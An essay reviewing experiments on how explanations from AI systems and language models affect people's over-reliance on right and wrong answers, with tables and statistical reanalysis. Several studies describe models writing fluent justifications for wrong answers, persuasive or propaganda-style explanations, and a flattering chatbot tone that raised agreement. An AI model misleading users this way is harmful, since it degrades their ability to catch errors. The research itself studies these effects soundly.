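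### Checking as a choice

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking an answer is worth the effort, and that in most earlier experiments checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They reject the reading of these results in which explanations lead people to agree uncritically and over-reliance is a bias that explanations cannot correct.

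Their account borrows from behavioural economics. A person who receives a prediction can rely on it, which takes almost no effort but means being wrong whenever the AI is wrong. Or they can engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. Each strategy has drawbacks, such as the time and concentration it takes, and benefits, such as payment or the satisfaction of being right. People tend to choose the one that seems most worthwhile. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes engaging easy enough to be the better choice.

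Vasconcelos and colleagues set this out in words, but a simple formula makes the logic clearer. Let *b* be the value of a right answer and *p* the probability that the AI is right. Let *s* be the cost of solving the task alone and *v* the cost of checking the AI's answer with the help of the explanation. Suppose that solving and checking both always lead to the right answer. Relying is then worth *pb* on average, while engaging is worth *b* minus the smaller of the two costs. Engaging is the better choice when

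min(*s*, *v*) < (1 − *p*)*b*.

The right-hand side is a person's expected loss from trusting the AI blindly. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 50 cents, that loss is 10 cents. An explanation turns someone who would have relied on the AI into someone who checks only if solving the task takes more than 10 cents' worth of effort and checking takes less. If solving takes less than that, people will engage anyway. If checking takes more, they will rely on the AI with or without the explanation.

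This fits the results on reviews and law-school questions reasonably well. People have to read a review to check whether a few highlighted words reflect its tone, and reading the review is the whole task. Working through an argument for a law-school answer takes about as much thought as answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues make a similar point about estimating calories from a photograph of food, where adding up a list of ingredients may be as much work as judging the total by eye.

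The formula also implies that as the AI becomes more accurate, a person can gain less by checking any single answer. A given explanation will therefore prompt less checking, even though each remaining error may matter as much as before.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes, because they could control how difficult the mazes were. They recruited people through the website Prolific, showed them a maze with four possible exits and asked which was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, or read it as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path always went through a wall.

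The table gives the main results as differences in over-reliance between two conditions. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, so zero means no difference and a positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Maze | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone vs highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion alone vs highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
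| Suggestion alone vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents per maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

If the scale is log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion on the hard mazes were between five and six times as high without the highlighted path as with it. In an exploratory analysis, highlighting also improved overall accuracy on these mazes. Highlighting made no detectable difference on the easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance. The benefit on medium mazes was smaller than Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted and could have been due to chance.

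Written directions, the condition closest to a natural-language explanation, contained the same path as the highlighting but did not detectably reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty. A reader has to turn each word into a move and keep track of the position in the maze, which may take longer than looking for the exit. The result shows that an explanation can contain everything needed to expose an error and still not help. It doesn't show that words are a poor way to explain things in general, since a route through a maze is unusually hard to follow in words.

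Vasconcelos and colleagues then tried to make the errors impossible to miss. One group of 15 people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Each person saw about three wrong suggestions, so the result is based on only about 45 decisions. It also has limited practical value, because an AI that could detect its path crossing a wall would not suggest that exit.

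The bonus experiment is the best evidence that people choose whether to check. Among 114 people working on hard mazes, raising the payment for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance. If over-reliance came from a bias that operated regardless of the stakes, the larger payment should not have reduced it. In a final experiment with 76 people, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to follow, as the account predicts. Payment isn't the only factor, though, because highlighting reduced over-reliance on hard mazes in the first experiment, which offered no bonus.

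The central claim is that explanations help more as the task gets harder. The three estimates of highlighting's benefit rise with difficulty, but their intervals overlap heavily, and Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the conditions within each level of difficulty instead of testing whether the benefit grew. The interval for the easy mazes is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one on hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the easy-maze result as confirming that highlighting makes no difference there, but it shows only that the experiment couldn't detect one.

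Mazes also suit explanations very well, because readers can see when a wrong path crosses a wall. Few real explanations contain such a clear sign of error, and the quoted sentence about Saint Anthony of Padua did not.

### Whether an answer can be checked at all

Fok and Weld's related theory is that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the prediction. The maze results suggest that the theory should also account for how much effort verification takes. People given written directions could make the same check as with a highlighted path, but they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. A larger bonus reduced over-reliance without making verification easier.

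Fok and Weld are more pessimistic, however, because they argue that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the AI's answer easy to verify. An AI's explanation cannot prove that a borrower will repay a loan or that a pupil will pass next term's exam. It may point to relevant facts, such as a history of missed payments, but the person still has to judge how much those facts matter, which was the original task. On this view, better explanations would do little to improve loan decisions, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues would at least look for a format that made the judgement easier.

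Like Fok and Weld's theory, the cost-benefit account is easy to fit to known results. The maze experiments are stronger evidence than most because the researchers fixed the difficulty in advance and registered most of their predictions. A similar test with natural-language explanations would have to measure how long people take to solve a question alone and how long they take to check an answer with the explanation, and then use those times to predict which explanations will reduce over-reliance.

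### Persuasive explanations from a language model

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used predictions of the kind that Fok and Weld consider hard to verify. Participants saw a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a pupil would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. The AI predictions came from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and were right about two-thirds of the time for pupils and about three-quarters of the time for incomes.

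The 320 participants made 20 decisions each and were told after each one whether they had been right. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or what the prompt called "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The explanations appeared word by word, partly to discourage skipping. A neutral explanation might list a pupil's two absences, lack of failed classes and hours of study as reasons to expect a pass. One explanation in the propaganda style described a 28-year-old manager as "a beacon of success and prosperity in the land of opportunity".

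| Condition | How often people followed the AI, compared with the prediction alone | People more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | – | 24 of 80 (30.0%) |
| Neutral explanation | More often (*p* = 0.03) | 25 of 80 (31.2%) |
| Persuasive explanation | Possibly more often (*p* < 0.09) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| Propaganda style | No clear difference | 19 of 80 (23.8%) |

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately, but neither prediction held. The neutral explanation had the clearest effect on reliance, and the propaganda may have been too crude to convince anyone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (*p* = 0.44), which accounted for only about 1% of its variation. Fewer people outperformed the AI when given persuasive explanations, but this could also be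 chance.

The flat accuracy is not very informative by itself. With a model that is right about 70% of the time, accepting five percentage points more of both right and wrong predictions would raise accuracy by only two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Another comparison is more informative. With explanations, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right, and explanations seemed to weaken that distinction. Marusich and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance and report no test of it, so it needs repeating.

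These explanations gave participants almost no new information. The absences, study hours and failed classes were already in the table, and GPT-4o only arranged them into an argument for its prediction. A confidence score would have added information that was not in the table. The experiment had no group that saw one, but Marusich and several of the same colleagues had found in 2024 that showing people how uncertain a prediction was led to better decisions than showing the prediction alone.

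### More agreement about used cars

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues also varied how much detail people saw about the AI's advice. Half of the participants saw only the overall verdict on the price, and the other half also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the car's specifications. Half of each group also got worded explanations, which made four groups of 60 people.

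| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

From the first row to the last, acceptance of right advice rose by nearly ten points and acceptance of wrong advice by more than eight, so the gap between them hardly changed. Most of the five-point gain in correct decisions therefore came from people agreeing with the advice more often, as Mishra and colleagues also conclude. Their name for the last column, "appropriate reliance", makes the fullest display look more successful than it was.

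People rejected the advice in 30.5% of all decisions, and in about two-thirds of those cases the advice was right. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging such behaviour, which lead to opposite conclusions. Outcome-graded reliance, the usual standard, depends on whether each decision was correct. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows whoever is more likely to be right, given what they could have known. The explanations improved people's strategy, since the AI judged prices more accurately than they did, but did not help them see which prices it had misjudged.

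When the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications matched, showing them had the unintended effect of raising acceptance of both right advice (from 70.8% to 80.0%) and wrong advice (from 62.5% to 75.0%). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts matched, so agreement was no sign of accuracy. People seem to have taken two matching verdicts as confirmation, though both came from the same language model.

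### Explanations that people barely read

Part of the trouble may be that people do not study explanations closely. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw which facts had mattered most to it, shown by highlighting, a bar chart or a written text. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases.

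Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where everyone already agreed with the AI. But the result fits the idea that people read explanations when doing so might help. Participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. People who took less than two seconds were as accurate as those who took longer, so the quick decisions were not careless.

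When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its answer in 48% of cases if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Written explanations made switching more likely, especially for people who reported no experience with AI. Their odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, although the 95% interval is wide, from 2 to 22. For people who reported experience, the odds were about 1.8 times as high.

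Inexperienced people who read the text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Experienced people switched in 51.1% of cases when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues did this analysis after they could not carry out their original plan, and they compared the subgroups without a formal test. The result is a reason to record people's experience in future experiments, but it does not firmly establish who is vulnerable to written explanations.

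### Results pooled across experiments

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues statistically combined the results of earlier experiments. According to Mishra and colleagues, it found a benefit from AI assistance but no further benefit from explanations. Most of the evidence concerned explanations made of rules or lists of influential features, so it applies only indirectly to natural-language explanations.

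In a larger 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Big Medium, a design agency, reports in its summary of the analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together, across more than 300 measured effects.

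An average of this kind combines easy mazes with hard ones and highlighted words with quoted evidence, so it could be close to zero even if some explanations help and others do harm. It also measures overall performance, where catching fewer of the AI's errors can cancel out the benefit of accepting more of its right answers. The pooled results are good evidence that, without knowing the kind of explanation or task, we should not expect adding an explanation to improve decisions. They are much weaker evidence about a passage that lets someone check a factual answer in a few seconds, because few of the experiments tested anything like that.

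## Language-model answers with explanations, sources and retrieved evidence

The model in the 2021 experiment could only copy its explanations from Wikipedia, so its wrong answers often came with a sentence that did not support them. A large language model writes its own explanations, and it can generate as fluent a justification for a wrong answer as for a right one. Readers who look for poor explanations as a sign of error may therefore not find any.

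Chatbot users get these explanations whether or not they ask for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that language models rarely give an answer alone. They think this is because developers tune the models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed replies. They use "explanation" to mean the supporting details in a reply, whether or not those details reflect how the model reached its answer.

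In an early experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023), people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall. But they did worse when ChatGPT's explanation supported the wrong verdict. The experiment had only 16 people in each condition, and there are now larger ones.

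### Explanations, links and contradictions

In June 2024, Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. People could send as many messages as they liked. They agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong.

Follow-up questions hardly helped. When participants repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. People seemed to catch errors mainly when they noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself or when they checked its sources. One participant accepted a wrong answer about grains of rice on a Go board until they saw from a source that ChatGPT had the wrong board size.

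The main experiment tested these features on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, half included a one-paragraph explanation, and half included three links to web pages, with each person seeing each of the eight combinations once.

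ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to defend. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Participants could follow the links but were told not to search the web themselves. In the table, accepting an answer means giving the same answer as Theta. The last two columns follow from the first two.

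| Theta's reply | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. To find questions that people could not answer from memory, they kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had got right. On such questions, the wrong answer usually sounds more plausible. Even with links, people did little better than chance. Everyone received $3.75 however many questions they got right, so they had little reason to work hard. On the cost-benefit account of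 checking, that should keep reliance high.

When answers had no links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both. The evidence is stronger for right answers, since a 4.6-point rise could easily be due to chance in a comparison of this size. But the researchers detected no difference between the two effects, and when answers had links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points and of right answers by 6.5.

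When answers had no explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was significant (*p* = 0.002). So links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas explanations mostly made them more likely to accept answers.

Many chatbots and AI search engines now give an explanation and links together. When people saw both, they accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone. Adding the explanation removed most of the protection that the links gave against errors.

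This may be because readers thought ChatGPT justified its wrong answers about as well as its right ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the explanations justified the answers at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When answers came without links, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

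Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations of right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Another said that all mammals except the platypus bear live young, then mentioned echidnas, which lay eggs.

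People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent (*p* = 0.002). However, Kim and colleagues found these inconsistencies in ChatGPT's explanations rather than adding them, so the comparison is between three questions and nine others. People may have been more suspicious of the answers to those three questions for other reasons. An inconsistency in this experiment always meant that the answer was wrong, but people still usually accepted the answer.

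### How often people followed the links

The benefit of links is surprising given how rarely people used them. Participants followed at least one link only about a quarter of the times they could. Of the 308 participants, 189 never followed any, while 45 followed at least one every time.

When people followed a link, they accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% when they saw links but ignored them. They also accepted more of the right answers, 82% compared with 75%, and spent roughly a minute longer on the question. These comparisons don't show how much the web pages helped, because people chose whether to open them, and those who did may already have been more careful.

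Links can also affect people who don't follow them. In written comments, several participants said that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave none. That reaction would raise acceptance of any answer with links, right or wrong, so it could explain part of the higher acceptance of right answers but not the lower acceptance of wrong ones. Irrelevant or invented links would have the same effect. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources did not support, so the good links in this experiment were probably better than those users often got.

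### Retrieved passages compared with a written justification

A system can show the relevant part of a source instead of linking to it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared this with an explanation written by a language model. Participants checked a table of facts taken from a set of documents. Researchers and lawyers increasingly use AI to fill in such tables.

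The documents were three news articles about protecting threatened animals, one of them on the capercaillie, a large grouse found in Scotland. A language model had filled in five entries for each article, including where the study took place and what it found. The researchers had the model produce plausible wrong entries and swapped them in so that, on average, 30% of the entries people saw were wrong. For example, they changed the location of the capercaillie study to Alberta, Canada.

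The experiment had three groups of 54 people. Only one group could read and search the whole article. Another saw three paragraphs that a standard search formula had picked because they shared words with the entry. The third saw an explanation from a language model that had been given the article.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
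| Correct decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted entries overall | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accepted right entries (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Accepted wrong entries (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI that filled in the table (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two rows of estimates come from the figures for accuracy and overall acceptance, on the assumption that exactly 30% of entries were wrong. If *A* is the share of entries that people accepted and *C* the share of correct decisions, then acceptance of wrong entries is

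*F* = (*A* − *C* + 0.3)/0.6.

For the written explanation, this gives (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 0.6. Irons and colleagues tested performance on wrong entries directly, and people with the written explanation did significantly worse than either other group.

The explanation saved 20 seconds, and the differences in overall accuracy were not significant (*p* = 0.08). But the explanation group did better on the right entries, which were the majority, and worse on the wrong ones. If half of the entries had been wrong and people had kept the same acceptance rates, accuracy would have been about 82% with the whole article, 82% with the paragraphs and 69% with the explanation.

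Whether the explanation made people worse at telling right entries from wrong ones depends on the measure. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong entries fell from about 65 points with the article to 39 with the explanation. However, *d′* differed little across the three groups (roughly 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8), because it gives a lot of weight to changes near 100%, such as the rise from 91% to 98% for right entries. By that measure, the explanation mostly lowered people's threshold for accepting entries (*c* fell from about −0.35 to −1.2). Values this close to the ceiling are unstable, so relying on either measure alone would be unwise. For someone responsible for the table, the practical result is the same on either measure, because people accepted more than twice as many errors with the explanation.

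The study's design probably made the explanation more persuasive than it deserved to be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each entry and explain why it thought the entry was correct or not, but they had asked the model to justify the entry. The model sometimes produced an argument against a wrong entry anyway, and the researchers kept those replies. People who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to defer to it. An accurate label, such as "the AI's argument for this answer", might have reduced over-reliance.

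The paragraphs also made people doubt right entries, much as irrelevant evidence made people doubt right answers in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. People who saw the paragraphs accepted only about 84% of right entries, compared with 91% for people who had the article. The problem seems to have been worse for entries that summarised or combined information from several places, such as a list of threats to the animal. Three paragraphs may not cover everything in such a list, and a cautious reader may reject what they can't confirm. People with the explanation accepted far more of these entries than either of the other groups and were less accurate than people with the article. On simple entries, such as a location, accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. Irons and colleagues call this split by entry type exploratory.

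Unlike Kim and colleagues, they excluded people who repeatedly failed to open the supporting material. Their results therefore apply to people who look at that material, and suggest that looking at an argument for an answer isn't enough to help people decide whether to trust it.

### Fact-checking with the evidence in the same window

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) examined both explanations and evidence in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to imagine that their job was to publish verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. For each of eight claims, people chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. Half of the model's verdicts were wrong.

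One group read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, which showed where the claim and the evidence agreed or conflicted. The comparison group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. Everyone could click to reveal two short extracts from the documents the model had used, without leaving the page.

The tea-bag claim shows how useful such an extract could be. The model labelled as true, with 73% certainty, the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. One extract, from a company that sells plastic-free tea bags, contained the words "Yes, but not all tea bags." A reader needed no expertise to see that this contradicted the model's verdict. The materials appear in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study.

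| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Difference | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |
| People who opened every extract | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions for which people said they used the extracts | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Decisions for which people said they used the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |

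People in all three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect on how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence.

Only three of the 208 people opened no extracts, and about two-thirds opened both extracts for every claim. People given an explanation opened fewer extracts, and some seem to have read the explanation as a summary. Those who reported more trust in the system said they used the explanations more and the extracts less, although both correlations were modest.

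The experiment cannot show that the extracts prevented over-reliance, because every group had them. Other features of the task may also have kept acceptance of wrong verdicts low. In a trial version, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers stopped asking them to choose between "true" and "false" and instead let them either use the verdict or do more research. People who were unsure could then avoid committing to an answer. Choosing more research carried no penalty, and people chose it for over a quarter of the right verdicts. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, anyone who rejected Theta's answer had to choose the opposite one.

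The certainty scores could not help people tell which verdicts were right, because the researchers had chosen claims so that the model was right equally often at high and low certainty. Even so, people used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. They said they had relied on the score in only 31% of decisions, so some may have underestimated its influence.

### Longer explanations and more honest wording

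A language model can also express its confidence within the explanation. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when given the explanations the models wrote by default. Longer explanations raised people's confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate.

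Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations to match how confident the model was. People's estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Default explanations evidently leave out useful information that the model could convey. However, participants gave probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting answers, so the result doesn't show whether they would have acted on their beliefs.

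Irons and colleagues report that, in a 2024 experiment with medical questions, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced trust in the AI and made people more accurate. The experiment shared several authors with the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. Like a confidence score, such phrases can help people spot errors only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong.

### People who always check and people who never do

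Most of the experiments so far restricted what people could look up. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) let 199 people consult anything they liked. They answered six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right half the time and gave links to its sources. A button opened a Google search for the question, and people could also use other websites or other chatbots. A browser extension that participants had agreed to install recorded the pages they visited. They earned 10 pence for each right answer.

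Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two visited at least one ordinary website (one that wasn't an AI tool) for each of the six questions, 63 visited none, and the other 54 visited one for only some of the questions. Only about 1% of visits to ordinary websites came from the chatbot's own links.

Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it by visiting an ordinary website (*p* = 0.92). The decision to check depended far more on the person than on the question. People with more trust in chatbots were less likely to check, and people were more likely to check if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. That judgement was only partly useful, because people who made it were also more likely to reject the chatbot's answer whether it was wrong or right.

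Checking ordinary websites did not predict accuracy either, whereas consulting another AI tool did. This is weak evidence against web searches in general, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately wrote questions with conflicting or misleading search results. They did so because chatbots answered most ordinary questions correctly. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the mosquito, and a quick search could easily lead someone to the same mistake. People also chose which tools to use, so the association between AI tools and accuracy may reflect who used them.

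The experiment also varied the chatbot's style. Half of the participants got neutral answers, and the other half got the same answers with emojis, friendly phrases and the opening "Amazing question!" The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the friendly chatbot (*p* = 0.03), which Yazan and colleagues describe as an effect of warmth on over-reliance. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer were also almost twice as high, and that result only narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). The friendly style seems to have made people more likely to agree in general. It could hardly have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, because it added no information about the answer.

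### Evidence that could count against the answer

An explanation is informative if the reader would have been likely to see something different had the answer been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts this precisely. If *E* is what the reader sees in the explanation, then

odds that the answer is right after reading *E* = odds before × P(*E* | right) / P(*E* | wrong).

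Suppose a model is right half the time, and it quotes a passage that clearly states its answer in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong. Seeing such a passage raises the odds that the model is right from even to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Now suppose the model writes a convincing argument every time, whether it is right or wrong. The argument is then no evidence that the answer is right, so readers should be no more confident after reading it. Readers who do become more confident will accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong.

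The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment come close to this second case. ChatGPT was instructed to defend each answer, and readers rated its arguments the same whether the answer was right or wrong. When people saw links without an explanation, they rated the justification slightly higher for right answers (4.45) than for wrong ones (3.90).

Copied text has an advantage because the model cannot change it to suit the answer. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the search formula searched for paragraphs resembling the entry, even when the entry was wrong. But it could only return paragraphs from the article, and none placed the capercaillie study in Alberta. The evidence sentence in the 2021 experiment had the same advantage over the human-written summary, although the experiment could not show that this was why the sentence did better.

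Generated text can also contain evidence. The reply about Brazil argued for the wrong answer, but a reader could use simple arithmetic on its figures to see that it was wrong. Warren and colleagues warn that even accurate quotations can mislead people if a system picks out only the sentences that favour its answer. To help readers judge an answer, an explanation needs to include something that the system did not tailor to that answer, and readers need to be able to compare the two easily.

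### Where the experiments disagree

The studies' results differ most clearly on whether written explanations increase over-reliance. Irons and colleagues found a very large increase, Kim and colleagues found a small one, and Warren and colleagues found no detectable increase. The last two estimates are similar, though. Explanations of the verdict raised use of wrong verdicts by 4 points in the fact-checking experiment, compared with 4.6 points for Theta's explanations without links. With 69 people in each of the fact-checking groups compared and four wrong verdicts per person, the true effect could easily have been 8 points higher or lower than the estimate. The fact-checking experiment therefore provides little evidence that extracts make explanations harmless.

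The much larger effect in the table-checking experiment is harder to reconcile with the others. Its participants could not see the source alongside the explanation, and they believed that a second AI had checked the entry. The comparison groups could also read the article itself or paragraphs from it, whereas Theta's bare answers gave people no evidence. Replacing good evidence with an argument should do more harm than adding an argument where there was no evidence.

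How much people checked also varied widely between the experiments. Participants followed Theta's links about a quarter of the time, while most people in the fact-checking experiment opened every extract. Opening an extract took one click and a few seconds of reading, and the task was explicitly about deciding whether to rely on the AI. Following a link meant leaving the page and searching a website for the relevant fact. The cost-benefit account predicts this difference, but it doesn't explain why some people in the chatbot experiment searched the web for all six questions and others for none. They had the same payment and tools, and differed mainly in how much they trusted chatbots before they started.

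## The same explanation read and heard

Participants in the language-model experiments read their explanations on a screen. Users of a voice assistant hear an explanation only once, at the assistant's pace. González and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding two groups of readers to their 2021 experiment. One group of 75 workers read the evidence sentence and another read the paragraph. Both also read the confidence score and article title that Norby gave to listeners, and judged the same 120 questions.

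### One sentence and one paragraph

The table shows the share of correct decisions in the four groups.

| | Evidence sentence | Paragraph | Paragraph minus sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard | 75.6% | 70.4% | −5.2 points (*p* < 0.01) |
| Read | 74.7% | 77.6% | +2.9 points (not significant) |
| Read minus heard | −0.9 points | +7.2 points (*p* < 0.01) | |

People judged answers about equally well whether they read or heard a single sentence of evidence. With a paragraph, listeners decided correctly about seven percentage points less often than readers. They also did worse than people who heard only the evidence sentence, even though the paragraph contained that sentence.

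González and colleagues conclude that the best explanation depends on whether people read it or hear it. There is good evidence that a paragraph is the wrong choice for speech, but much weaker evidence that it is the right choice for a screen, because its 2.9-point lead over the single sentence there could easily be due to chance. A designer might lose nothing by using the single sentence in both settings.

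They also compared conditions only in pairs. They did not test the interaction, which is whether the effect of adding text differs between listening and reading. A significant effect in speech and a non-significant one on screen do not establish that the two effects differ. The size of the interaction is

(77.6 − 74.7) − (70.4 − 75.6) = 8.1 points.

The published *p*-values give a rough idea of how precise the interaction estimate is. The 4.3-point difference between the spoken sentence and the spoken summary had a *p*-value below 0.01, so the standard error for a difference between two groups is less than about 1.7 points. The interaction involves four groups, so its standard error would be up to √2 times as large, or about 2.4 points. An effect of 8.1 points is more than three times that, so a direct test would probably have been significant. A weakness of this calculation, as of the original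 analysis, is that it assumes each kind of response helps equally on every question.

By the same reasoning, the comparison between hearing and reading the sentence has a margin of error of about three points. Hearing a single sentence was not detectably worse than reading it, but a two-point disadvantage would have been hard to detect.

Readers accepted 30% of wrong answers with the paragraph and 32% with the sentence, compared with 34% for people who heard the sentence. Given the accuracy figures, readers must have accepted about 85% of right answers with the paragraph and 81% with the sentence. This gives a *d′* of about 1.6 for reading the paragraph, 1.4 for reading the sentence and 1.5 for hearing the sentence. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was 55 percentage points when people read the paragraph but only 41 when they heard it.

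### The time that listening takes

González and colleagues also recorded the median time workers took on each question. The decision time in the table is this time minus the length of the recording.

| Response | Recording | Decision after listening | Total when heard | Total when read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 1.9 s | 8.3 s | 10.2 s | – |
| Confidence | 3.4 s | 6.0 s | 9.4 s | – |
| Human-written summary | 17.4 s | 7.0 s | 24.4 s | – |
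| Evidence sentence | 16.7 s | 7.6 s | 24.3 s | 10.4 s |
| Paragraph | 35.7 s | 9.2 s | 44.9 s | 16.1 s |

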